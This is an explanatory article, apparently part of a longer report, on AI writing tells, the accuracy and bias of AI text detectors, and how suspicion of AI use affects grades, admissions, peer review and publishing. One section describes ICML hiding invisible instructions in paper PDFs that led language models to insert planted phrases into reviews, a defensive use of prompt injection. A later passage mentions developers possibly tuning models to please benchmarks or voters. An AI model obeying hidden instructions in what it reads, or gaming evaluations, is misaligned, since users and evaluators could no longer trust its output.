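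A small amount of text in the medical preprints is probably human, because authors have little reason to polish acknowledgements or data availability statements with AI. Dashes hardly increased in these sections, which suggests that authors have not started using more of them when writing without AI. The sections are so short and formulaic that they reveal little about whether authors now avoid dashes.

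Word counts in papers are also hard to interpret. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) looked for words in arXiv abstracts that became more common and then less common within a three-year period. Many more style words did this in 2022–2025 than in any of eight earlier periods, while the number of topic words changed much less. As with "delve", either authors or newer models could have caused the declines. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) names both as possible causes of the declines in one publisher's articles.

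### How people can do both at once

Mezeklieva draws on the linguist Kristiansen's distinction between the effects of frequency and social judgement. People who often encounter a word tend to use it, whatever they think of its source. Social judgement affects their usage only if they associate the word with a group they want to resemble or keep away from. A person can therefore delete every dash from an email for fear of sounding like ChatGPT, but still say "showcase" in a meeting without knowing where they picked it up.

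It is plausible that people avoid the AI words they have been told about and adopt those they do not notice, but nobody has tested this directly. The podcast data fit this account, since "delve", which had become a public joke, lost its gains, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" kept theirs. Falling exposure does not easily explain the difference, because GPT-5 stopped overusing most of the words that earlier models favoured, not only "delve". Habits may outlast exposure, though, and some words may fade later than others. Neither podcast study measured how widely people knew each word as a sign of AI writing, so the fall of "realm" in the smaller study is hard to assess.

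### A study that could measure avoidance

No published study appears to have measured how often people avoid the em dash when they write without AI. Such a study would need writing that certainly came from people alone, for example from supervised exams, and preferably from the same people before and after the dash became widely known as a sign of AI writing. Researchers could also ask the writers which signs they knew, and count features that models overuse but few readers recognise, such as the word "and". If people are avoiding the signs they know, only the well-known features should become rarer, and the change should be largest among writers who know them.

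Kosch and colleagues found no em dashes at all in some years of the CHI papers, because the way the volumes had been scanned affected which character ended up in the file. They got a stable series only by counting em dashes, en dashes, double hyphens and spaced hyphens together. A study of avoidance would need both this combined count and a count of em dashes alone, because a writer who avoids em dashes may use spaced hyphens to mark the same pauses. PubMed would be useless for such a study because it preserves typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts, according to *Em-ergence of the em-dash*.

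An experiment could establish the cause. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, would read that their audience would be looking for signs of AI. All of the volunteers would then write in an editor that blocks pasting and records every keystroke. The recording would show dashes that someone typed and then deleted, but not dashes that a writer decided against before typing.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than Tabach's. At three dashes per 1,000 words, a 300-word piece contains about one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-third drop, researchers would need about 130 writers in each group, even if everyone used dashes at the same underlying rate. Since some people use dozens of times as many dashes as others, researchers would need several times that many writers, unless each one also supplied an earlier writing sample. A survey would be cheaper, but some people who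 say they have given up the em dash may hardly have used it.

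## What automated detectors measure, and whom they misjudge

The main kinds of AI detector either measure how predictable a text is or learn from examples how human and machine writing differ. Neither kind checks a text against a list of known tells, although some writers avoid dashes for fear of detectors.

### Measuring predictability

To measure predictability, a detector runs the text through a language model. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the detector records the probability of the token that actually comes next. It then combines these probabilities into a single number, the perplexity:

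perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ to p_N are their probabilities. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

Language models mostly pick likely tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity, and a perplexity-based detector flags any text below a chosen threshold. The simplest detector in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the average log-probability of the tokens, which amounts to the same thing. Some products also measure burstiness, or how much predictability varies within a text, because human writing tends to vary more.

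The calculation treats "delve" like any other word. If the scoring model gave it a low probability, the word raises the perplexity and makes the text look more human. Plain or formulaic human prose can look machine-made. *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026), an article in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, says that early detectors easily misjudged rigorous scholars and people who were less fluent in English. Binoculars, a newer free detector, tries to correct for this with two related language models. It compares a text's perplexity with a measure of how improbable one model's predictions are under the other.

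### Learning from examples

Pangram and Originality.ai, two leading commercial detectors, are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes their competitor GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes it as a trained classifier.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built classifiers of their own in four steps:

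1. They took abstracts that the journal PNAS had published between 2009 and 2018, well before ChatGPT.
2. They had language models rewrite each abstract, so that every human text had a machine counterpart on the same subject.
3. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to tell 3,164 human abstracts from 3,164 rewrites.
4. They set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of a separate collection of human abstracts.

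A classifier trained on one model version's rewrites typically identified 99.9% of that version's other rewrites, without being given a list of signs to look for. The researchers had converted dashes and quotation marks to plain characters, so the classifier could not rely on the em dash character itself, although it could still use the number of dashes.

Classifiers can learn from many other habits, since Druck found nearly 13,000 tells besides the em dash in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, far more than any reader's list contains. GPT-5 no longer overuses "delve", yet in Nakajima and Mizuno's test Pangram missed only 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, the lowest miss rate for any of the 23 model versions. It is unknown which habits Pangram used to identify GPT-5's text, because detectors give no reasons for their results, as The Economist points out.

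Pangram divides a text into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window in which it puts the probability of AI text above 0.75, according to the AI conference NeurIPS (2026). Its score is the percentage of the text in flagged windows, which is easy to misread as an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote. 科技日报 reports that *Nature* tested Pangram on an article by Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at the publisher Frontiers, who said that AI had only polished a human draft. An older version scored the article 100% AI, and Pangram 4 scored it 96%.

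### The bias found in 2023

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

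Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others. To test whether vocabulary was responsible, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays and simplify that of the American essays. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to 11.8%, while the share of American essays flagged rose to 56.7%. The detectors were therefore less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after an AI had edited them. These results are good evidence that limited vocabulary caused many of the false positives.

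The samples were small, the two groups of writers differed in more than their first language, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, replied that its own product showed a significant difference only for texts under 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI writing.

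### Outside tests of current products

Commercial detectors now mislabel human writing as AI far less often, at least on ordinary English prose. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words by well-known authors, and produced its machine texts by giving models either a short instruction or five passages by an author to imitate.

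Two other tests used academic abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno ran one, and Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues reported the other in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a test of Pangram 4 on web pages from a control period, using up to 750 words of each.

| Test | Human texts | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
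|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | Pangram | 0% to 0.8%, by genre | 0% to 2% |
| | | GPTZero | 0% to 2.4% | 0% to 7% |
| | | Originality.ai | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 4.5% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | Pangram | 0% | 0% (short instruction), 10% (imitation) |
| | | GPTZero | 0% | 1%, 11% |
| | | Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3%, 18% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | Pangram | 0% | 3% (new abstracts) |
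| | | GPTZero | 0% | 16% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–2018 | Pangram | 0.02% | 6.5% to 79.8% (rewrites, by model) |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 0.01% | Not tested on these pages |

Some of these results make the detectors look better than they are. Jabarian and Imas chose the thresholds that worked best on their own texts, separately for each genre, which a school could not do. In Epoch AI's test, a detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human passages would still have had about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 495 human passages. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives in that test were fiction.

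Free detectors can be much worse. An open classifier that Jabarian and Imas tested for comparison flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on the genre. In Pratama's *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025), GPTZero flagged none of 72 human abstracts, but ZeroGPT flagged 17% and DetectGPT 32%.

Pangram's maker claims 99.98% accuracy, according to The Economist. It claims that Pangram 4 has a false positive rate of 0.0041% and catches 99.66% of AI text, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. The two errors on 20,100 web pages are compatible with that false positive rate, since a rate estimated from so few errors is very uncertain.

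The accuracy claim does not hold for machine texts that are harder to detect. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 30 of the 297 imitations, which lowered its accuracy across all passages to 97.2%. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, it missed four in five rewrites by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Both tests used version 3.3.2, which the company retired in September 2026, so Pangram 4 may do better.

Experts still disagree about detectors as a whole. Patrick Traynor and colleagues at the University of Florida (2026) conclude that current detectors are neither effective nor robust. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, had also been critical, but conceded in April 2026 that Pangram was quite accurate on text written entirely by the major models. The results in the table support that narrower conclusion.

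### How much of the bias remains

Unlike the tests in the table, Pratama compared native and non-native writers, using 36 abstracts from authors in English-speaking countries and 36 from authors elsewhere. GPTZero flagged none of the unaided abstracts in either group, but the sample is so small that its false positive rate could still be several percent.

A difference appeared after ChatGPT and Gemini improved the abstracts' readability. GPTZero then rated 25% of the non-native authors' texts (18 of 72) as entirely AI, compared with 11% of the native authors' (8 of 72). These counts are small, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, it affects the people with the most reason to ask a chatbot for help with their English.

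A much larger study of free detectors, *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), examined 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each before and after professional editing. On documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Four that used simple measures of predictability flagged nearly everything, which suggests badly set thresholds as much as bias, and the study had no native writers for comparison. Binoculars, which also relies on predictability, flagged almost nothing, so a detector of this kind can avoid wrongly flagging non-native English.

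Pangram says that version 3.3 reduced false positives on non-native writing but slightly increased them on human text that has gone through Google Translate. The large bias against non-native writers seen in 2023 has probably shrunk in the best products for unaided English, though nobody has shown that it is gone.

The risk of being flagged is greater for writers who let AI edit their work. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram flagged 64% of the old abstracts after Gemini refined them, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Karr and colleagues call these edits light, but they asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. When NeurIPS had GPT-5.5 proofread or lightly copyedit ten passages, Pangram flagged none. Detection seems to depend more on how much the AI rewrites than on whether someone used it.

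### Ten thousand essays

Suppose 10,000 students each write an essay without AI. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% will flag about 100 of them, and one with a rate of 0.01% will flag about one. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, published by Turnitin's competitor Pangram, gives Turnitin's reported rate on academic writing as 0.51%, which would mean about 51 students.

A student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each essay. If errors are independent, a student who hands in ten essays has a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag at the 1% rate, and a 0.1% chance at the 0.01% rate. In practice, false flags probably cluster on the same students, because people keep their style from one essay to the next.

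An average error rate can also hide a group at much higher risk. If the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of 1,000 students who write in a certain style and 0.5% of the other 9,000, the overall rate is still 1%, or 100 students. But students in the smaller group are 11 times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts count as flags. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely gave an "AI" label to college application essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts also counted.

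### Writing for the detector

Detectors change the style of writers who check their own drafts. A score comes without reasons, so a writer who gets a high one can only guess at the cause, change something and check again, as Farida Adamu did with a thesis. Lia Erisson, in the McGill Office for Science and Society article, describes avoiding consecutive long sentences as well as dashes. If a writer removes dashes while making other changes and the score falls, the writer may blame the dashes for the high score even if another change lowered it. A detector can therefore strengthen a popular belief about a sign of AI writing even if it doesn't rely on that sign. None of these studies counted how many writers revise this way.

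Such revisions can backfire. Simpler words made the American essays in Liang and colleagues' experiment look more like machine text. In Park and colleagues' study, professional editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. A draft revised to suit one detector may therefore do worse on another.

Writers who try several detectors often get conflicting results. Betts (2026) reports in *The AI Detection False Economy* that detectors scored an article written without AI as 100%, 78% and 42% AI. In Pratama's test, 44% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one of the three tools, but only 4% were flagged by at least two. Two leading products, Pangram and GPTZero, gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 news articles in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

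Some people use rewriting tools meant to make AI text pass as human. Pangram still caught most of the disguised text when Jabarian and Imas tested one such tool. But after Karr and colleagues used another on machine-written abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most about 4% of them. An author who openly has AI polish a draft can therefore face a higher risk of being flagged than someone who disguises a fully AI-generated text.

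### Retraining on new models

Detector companies retrain their detectors as new language models appear. To test how well detectors work before retraining, Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on an AI company's earlier model versions and tested them on the next one. The classifiers caught at least 85% of rewrites for 18 of 20 new versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their closest predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, classifiers did worse the more the vocabularies differed. An AI company that changes its model's vocabulary, for whatever reason, can therefore make detectors trained on the old one much less effective.

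Retraining a detector only on the newest models isn't enough, because text from older models stays in circulation. Classifiers trained on any of the three latest OpenAI versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Running a separate classifier for each of the 23 versions, and counting a text as AI-written if any of them flagged it, caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all the versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

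The human examples can also go out of date. Researchers measured most of these false positive rates on text written before ChatGPT, because they can be confident that people wrote it. Since then, people have adopted some of the models' words and begun to avoid others.

Karr and colleagues found no false positives among abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of unmodified abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Pangram's rate ranged from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Undisclosed AI use may well explain most of this, but the rates would also rise if people had begun to write more like the models. To measure the false positive rate for people writing now, researchers would need recent texts that they had watched people write.

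## Grading, peer review and publishing under suspicion

Teachers, admissions officers and editors often have to judge a text without knowing how its author produced it. Some of them use detectors. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that in a 2025 survey of American public school teachers of grades 6 to 12, 43% said they used detectors regularly and another 27% had tried them. Others go by their own idea of what AI writing looks like. Suspicion of AI use can now affect a person's marks, university application or publications.

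### Whether teachers can tell

In *Do teachers spot AI?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2024) tested whether teachers could recognize essays written by an early version of ChatGPT. Each participant read four English essays on whether relating well to students matters more for a teacher than knowing the subject. Two were by 11th-grade students in Germany and Switzerland who were learning English as a foreign language, and two were by ChatGPT. Each pair had one good essay and one weak one. The researchers prompted ChatGPT for each level with the descriptions of a high and a low score from the TOEFL marking guide.

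In the first experiment, 89 trainee teachers knew that half of the essays came from AI. They recognised 45% of ChatGPT's essays and 54% of the students', no better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 77%. The second experiment involved 200 teachers who were native speakers of English, mostly from Britain and North America. They knew only that AI had written some of the essays. They were right about 55% of the time and about 80% confident. Their suspicions depended heavily on how good an essay was:

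| Essay | Teachers who attributed it to AI |
|---|---|
| Weak, by a student | 17% |
| Weak, by ChatGPT | 11% |
| Good, by a student | 37% |
| Good, by ChatGPT | 64.5% |

The teachers seem to have treated good writing as a sign of AI. They suspected good student essays of being AI-written more than twice as often as weak ones. For good essays, an "AI" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 1.7. If a chatbot had written one good essay in five, a teacher's suspicion would raise the probability that an essay was AI-written from 20% to only about 30%. For weak essays, the verdicts gave no reliable information about whether AI had written them. A student could have avoided suspicion by asking ChatGPT for a weak essay, but would have received a lower mark.

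The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because every participant read the same two ChatGPT essays and chatbots have changed since. But later work doesn't suggest that academics have learned to recognize AI writing. *The Impact Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments* (Tsay, 2025) reports that AI can complete "authentic" assignments, which imitate real-world tasks, without experienced academics detecting it.

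### What suspicion does to a mark

In the second experiment by Fleckenstein and colleagues, teachers gave about the same marks to essays they attributed to AI as to essays of similar quality they attributed to students. But no student's grade depended on those marks, and the teachers had no rule against AI to enforce.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but in 2025 GPTZero still classed at least one of the five required essays as mainly AI-written for 56% of them. The admissions office did not use detectors and had no procedure for penalising AI use. Even so, in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after the researchers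 adjusted for some 400 characteristics of the applicants. That comes to 3.5 points for a typical applicant who used AI. When they also adjusted for the quality of the essays, which AI tended to improve, the gap grew to 6 points.

To test whether staff could have recognised the essays, the researchers asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written. GPTZero classified 68% of the essays the officers suspected as AI-written. This is better than chance, but if GPTZero's classifications were right, about a third of the officers' suspicions were wrong.

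The officers would probably make more mistakes with real applications, because fewer of the essays are AI-written than in the test. In 2023 and 2024, applicants who used AI had 2.3 AI-written essays on average. If that was also true in 2025, about 26% of all essays were AI-written. If officers suspected essays as readily as they did in the test, only about 42% of the essays they suspected would be AI-written, even though most applicants had used AI for at least one.

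The officers also gave lower ratings to the essays they suspected. Each step towards "very likely AI" on a six-point scale went with a rating about 0.11 points lower, even after the researchers adjusted for automated quality scores and for whether AI had written the essay. Actual AI authorship made no clear difference to the ratings. An applicant who wrote every word could therefore lose marks for seeming to have used AI. Cause and effect are uncertain, because the officers may have grown suspicious of essays they already disliked for reasons the automated scores missed.

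Jiahui Luo and Phillip Dawson interviewed 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area, and some said they deducted marks for suspected AI use even in assignments that permitted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* (2025). One suggested that a student who achieves the same quality without AI is more capable and so deserves a higher grade. Academics changed their minds when someone pointed out that the guidelines allowed AI as long as students declared it. The interviews can't show how common the practice is, but they show that students who follow the written rules can still lose marks for breaking an unwritten one.

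Luo and Dawson suggest deducting marks only when AI has kept students from showing the ability the task is meant to test. By that standard, a language student who let a chatbot write an essay should lose marks, because the essay doesn't show how well the student writes.

### What universities can ask for

Teachers have good reason to suspect that many students use AI. According to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees*, Igor Chirikov of the University of California, Berkeley, examined the marks of more than 500,000 students at a large university in Texas. In courses whose assignments AI could do, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, or 30%, from its 2022 level, which implies a rise from about 43% to 56%. The inflation was in homework, and Chirikov did not find it to the same extent in exams taken in person. AI is the obvious explanation,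 which is a good argument for supervised exams, but teachers can't tell from these results which students used it.

Official advice on AI detectors seems to differ widely from everyday practice. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that many major universities in the United States and Britain now caution staff against detectors, while schools and publishers have no general ban on them. It also cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. The 2025 survey's figure was much lower, at 43%, perhaps because the two surveys asked different teachers or worded the question differently. Many American schools have not decided whether students may use AI for coursework, according to Fortune (2026). The risk of an accusation may therefore depend on who teaches the class.

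*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that institutions should agree on rules for using detectors instead of leaving them to individual instructors. It would allow detectors but recommends combining their scores with other evidence, such as keystroke logs, recordings of the writing session, or a comparison between take-home and supervised essays. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest adding an oral examination to test whether students understand what they handed in. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), which compares student and AI essays in Korean, is stricter. It rejects any use of its scores to accuse individual students, because the scores describe averages and can't establish who wrote a particular essay.

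The researchers in *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) settled a suspicion of AI writing without relying on a detector score. They ran 36 student submissions through two detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, whose scores for the same text differed by 26 percentage points on average and once by almost 80. They then set the scores aside and relied on an expert, who singled out one submission. When they asked the student, the student admitted that AI had written it. Nobody knows whether AI also wrote any of the other 35.

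A supervised writing test helps only if the teacher interprets it properly. During the "delve" dispute, Ruona Meyer described a case in which a lecturer's detector flagged a student's coursework and then a paragraph he wrote in class. If he wrote that paragraph without AI, as the setting was meant to ensure, the second flag was evidence against the detector, and the first deserved less trust.

### A tell planted in peer review

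Academic conferences have similar problems with peer reviewers, who may let a model write the report that decides a paper's fate. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had two rules for reviewers in 2026. Under the strict one, they could not use language models at all. Under the permissive one, they could use a model to understand a paper or polish a review, but had to judge the paper themselves. To catch people who broke the strict rule, the organisers planted a tell:

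1. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper.
2. They hid an instruction in the paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the hidden instructions exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. They estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of any false positive among the roughly 53,000 reviews under the strict rule, or about 1 in 500 million per review. In trials, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of around 400 million for a review copied from a model that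 had read the PDF, compared with 1.7 for a teacher's suspicion of a good essay.

But the method misses most violations. Reviewers could avoid it by removing the instruction or rewriting the model's text, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of reviewers under the strict rule admitted using a model when surveyed after the review process had ended. The survey left out reviewers who had already been caught. The same researchers ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, which classed only about half of those under the strict rule as human-written.

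Acting on Pangram's verdicts would have put roughly 25,000 reviews under suspicion instead of 795. Many of those suspicions might have been correct, but a conference could hardly have investigated them all. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often mistook human reviews that AI had only polished for AI-written ones. They note that even a low false positive rate would produce hundreds of wrongful accusations at a conference of this size.

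The harm done by the AI use is less clear. ICML had randomly assigned some papers to one rule or the other, and the acceptance rates were almost the same, at 27.0% under the strict rule and 26.5% under the permissive one. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer. Many reviewers broke whichever rule they had, so the comparison measures the effects of the rules more than the effects of AI. The organisers said that they were punishing a broken agreement and made no judgement about the quality of the reviews.

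In 2026, the machine learning conference ICLR used AI detectors only to decide which papers and reviews its senior reviewers should examine. It acted only on concrete evidence, such as false claims or references to papers that don't exist. Authors who used AI extensively without disclosing it also faced rejection. ICLR (2026) later reported rejecting 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review for breaches of procedure or content rules, a total that covers much more than AI use.

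### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026, the preprint server arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. Using AI is still allowed. A ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what the model wrote, according to a statement by arXiv's Thomas Dietterich reproduced in FlowingData (2026). Frequent em dashes and uses of "delve" would not meet this standard, but invented references do, as do chatbot remarks left in the text, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

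According to the statement, banned authors who return must first get their papers accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described a milder version of this rule to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Only some authors would have to do this, depending on the reason for the ban, and the requirement would typically end after three papers. An algorithm picks out suspect papers, and readers can report others.

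This standard protects people who merely write like a chatbot, but it also lets through any AI-written paper whose author has removed the obvious traces. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The number of papers makes enforcement harder. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026 despite a limit on submissions per author.

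An earlier, much less precise arXiv rule barred computer science review papers, which survey existing research, unless they had already been published elsewhere. arXiv justified the rule by the amount of AI text in such papers but gave no figures. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, found that AI text was more common in review papers than in others, but that the other papers included almost six times as many AI-generated ones because there are so many more of them. The rule also keeps out surveys that people wrote themselves, and it could halve the number of papers in the category on computers and society.

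### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The most prominent publishing dispute of 2026 was over "The Serpent in the Grove", a story by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. It won the Caribbean regional award of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and the literary magazine *Granta* published it. On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, posted that a "100% AI generated story" appeared to have won. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reproduces the post and describes how the claim spread. Allegations against several other winners followed.

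*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, showed the story to the chatbot Claude, which responded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". This was weak evidence, since nobody had measured how often Claude is wrong about such stories. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, at first relied on the writers' word. All five regional winners had "personally stated that no AI" was involved, according to Lovelace, who was not convinced, in *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence*.

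The foundation then spent a month reviewing the winning stories. On 22 June its director-general announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) that the foundation was satisfied the writers had not used AI to write them. Its staff had talked to all the regional winners about how they worked and had examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. They had not run the stories through AI tools, because detectors can't give conclusive proof and because the foundation was concerned about artistic ownership and consent for unpublished work. The second reason is less convincing for the winning stories, which *Granta* had already published.

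Dated drafts are better evidence than the style of the finished story, because they can show the text developing. But the foundation was defending its own prize, and its statement includes none of the drafts, so outsiders can't assess that evidence. No one has publicly proved that any of the winners used AI.

The dispute still had consequences after the foundation cleared the writers. *Granta* changed its editorial policy, and Farook thanked the magazine for hosting the winning stories and looked forward to "new conversations and platforms". The foundation also postponed opening the 2027 prize from the autumn to January while it reviewed its safeguards, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns*.

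### Who pays for mistakes

False accusations happen, but it is hard to say how often. In a 2023 survey cited in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this about twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey had no way to verify these reports, and some students who had used AI may have denied it.

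The same paper collects accounts by autistic people. A professor believed being autistic was the reason someone had wrongly attributed their emails to AI. A student whose professor had falsely accused her of using AI thought her "formulaic" writing might resemble a chatbot's. To test whether detectors are biased against autistic writers, the researchers ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's detector for GPT-2. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut longer posts to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

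These differences are statistically significant, but they amount to only four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The detector dates from 2019, and posting in a forum is an imperfect sign of being autistic. Posts from the autism forums were slightly less predictable on average, so the study doesn't support the common explanation that autistic people write more predictably. The study gives some reason to test current products for this bias, but it can't show that they have it.

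The evidence about people who learned a formal kind of English in countries such as Nigeria and Kenya consists mainly of personal accounts. They plausibly face more suspicion, because some readers treat formal words as a sign of AI, but no study appears to have compared how often teachers accuse them and other students. Nor does any study appear to have made such a comparison for writers like Lia Erisson, who used plenty of dashes before ChatGPT existed. Park and colleagues point out that comparing groups of writers is difficult because the groups may also differ in their topics and habits.

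A penalty for AI use can affect one group more than another even if every accusation is correct. In the admissions study, 69.3% of international applicants in 2025 had submitted an AI-written essay, compared with 38.6% of domestic ones. GPTZero showed no sign of wrongly flagging international applicants more often. Using AI also improved international applicants' essays the most. Whether the penalty is unfair to them depends on what the essays are for. If the programme wants to know how well applicants write English, it has reason to discount AI-written essays, but if it mainly wants to learn about their experience and plans, the penalty is harder to defend.

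Some penalties also fall on people who broke no rule. ICML rejected 497 papers because an author of each, required to review for the conference as a condition of submitting, had used AI in a review. That author's colleagues lost the paper too. arXiv likewise holds responsible all co-authors who agreed to be named on a paper. For collaborations of thousands of people, however, CERN Courier reports that arXiv would leave the main punishment to the collaboration.

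### How writers protect themselves

Some students try to avoid suspicion by changing how they write. Erisson, who did so, concludes in the McGill Office for Science and Society article that writing "humanly" now means writing less creatively. In the experiments with teachers, weak essays aroused the least suspicion. This suggests that students who want to avoid suspicion have a reason to write worse, though they will probably get lower marks for it.

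Keeping records is a better defence, as the Commonwealth winners found when the foundation asked for their drafts. A student can save notes and dated versions, or write in a program that stores every change. These records aren't conclusive, because someone can type out a chatbot's answer. The log would then show an essay written from beginning to end with few corrections, which is unusual but possible for a person. Students who draft on paper or overwrite a single file may have little to show even if they did all the work. It would be unfair to treat missing drafts as proof of AI use, particularly if nobody told students to keep them.

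Declaring AI use is also risky for students. Some academics Luo and Dawson interviewed were inclined to mark down permitted use, so a student who admits to it may do worse than one who hides it. Luo and Dawson recommend that teachers tell students, for each assignment, how AI use could affect the grade.

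## How tests of AI models score the tells

Judgements like those teachers and editors make about people's writing also shape how models write. Developers test each new model against its predecessor and its rivals, and they want it to score well. If a test gives higher scores to writing with fewer em dashes, a developer can raise a model's score by making it use fewer. The same change can happen without anyone intending it. If a laboratory trains five versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on such a test, that version will tend to use fewer dashes than the average of the five.

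These tests mostly score finished models, unlike the reward signals that produced the goblins during training. But a laboratory can also use a test's method as a reward.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring models' personality traits, mentions concerns about an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the ranking site Chatbot Arena. That version was wordy and used many emojis. The style is consistent with Meta trying to please the site's voters, but doesn't prove it on its own.

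### Votes by users

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena, which became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By September 2025, the site had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models, according to Contrary Research.

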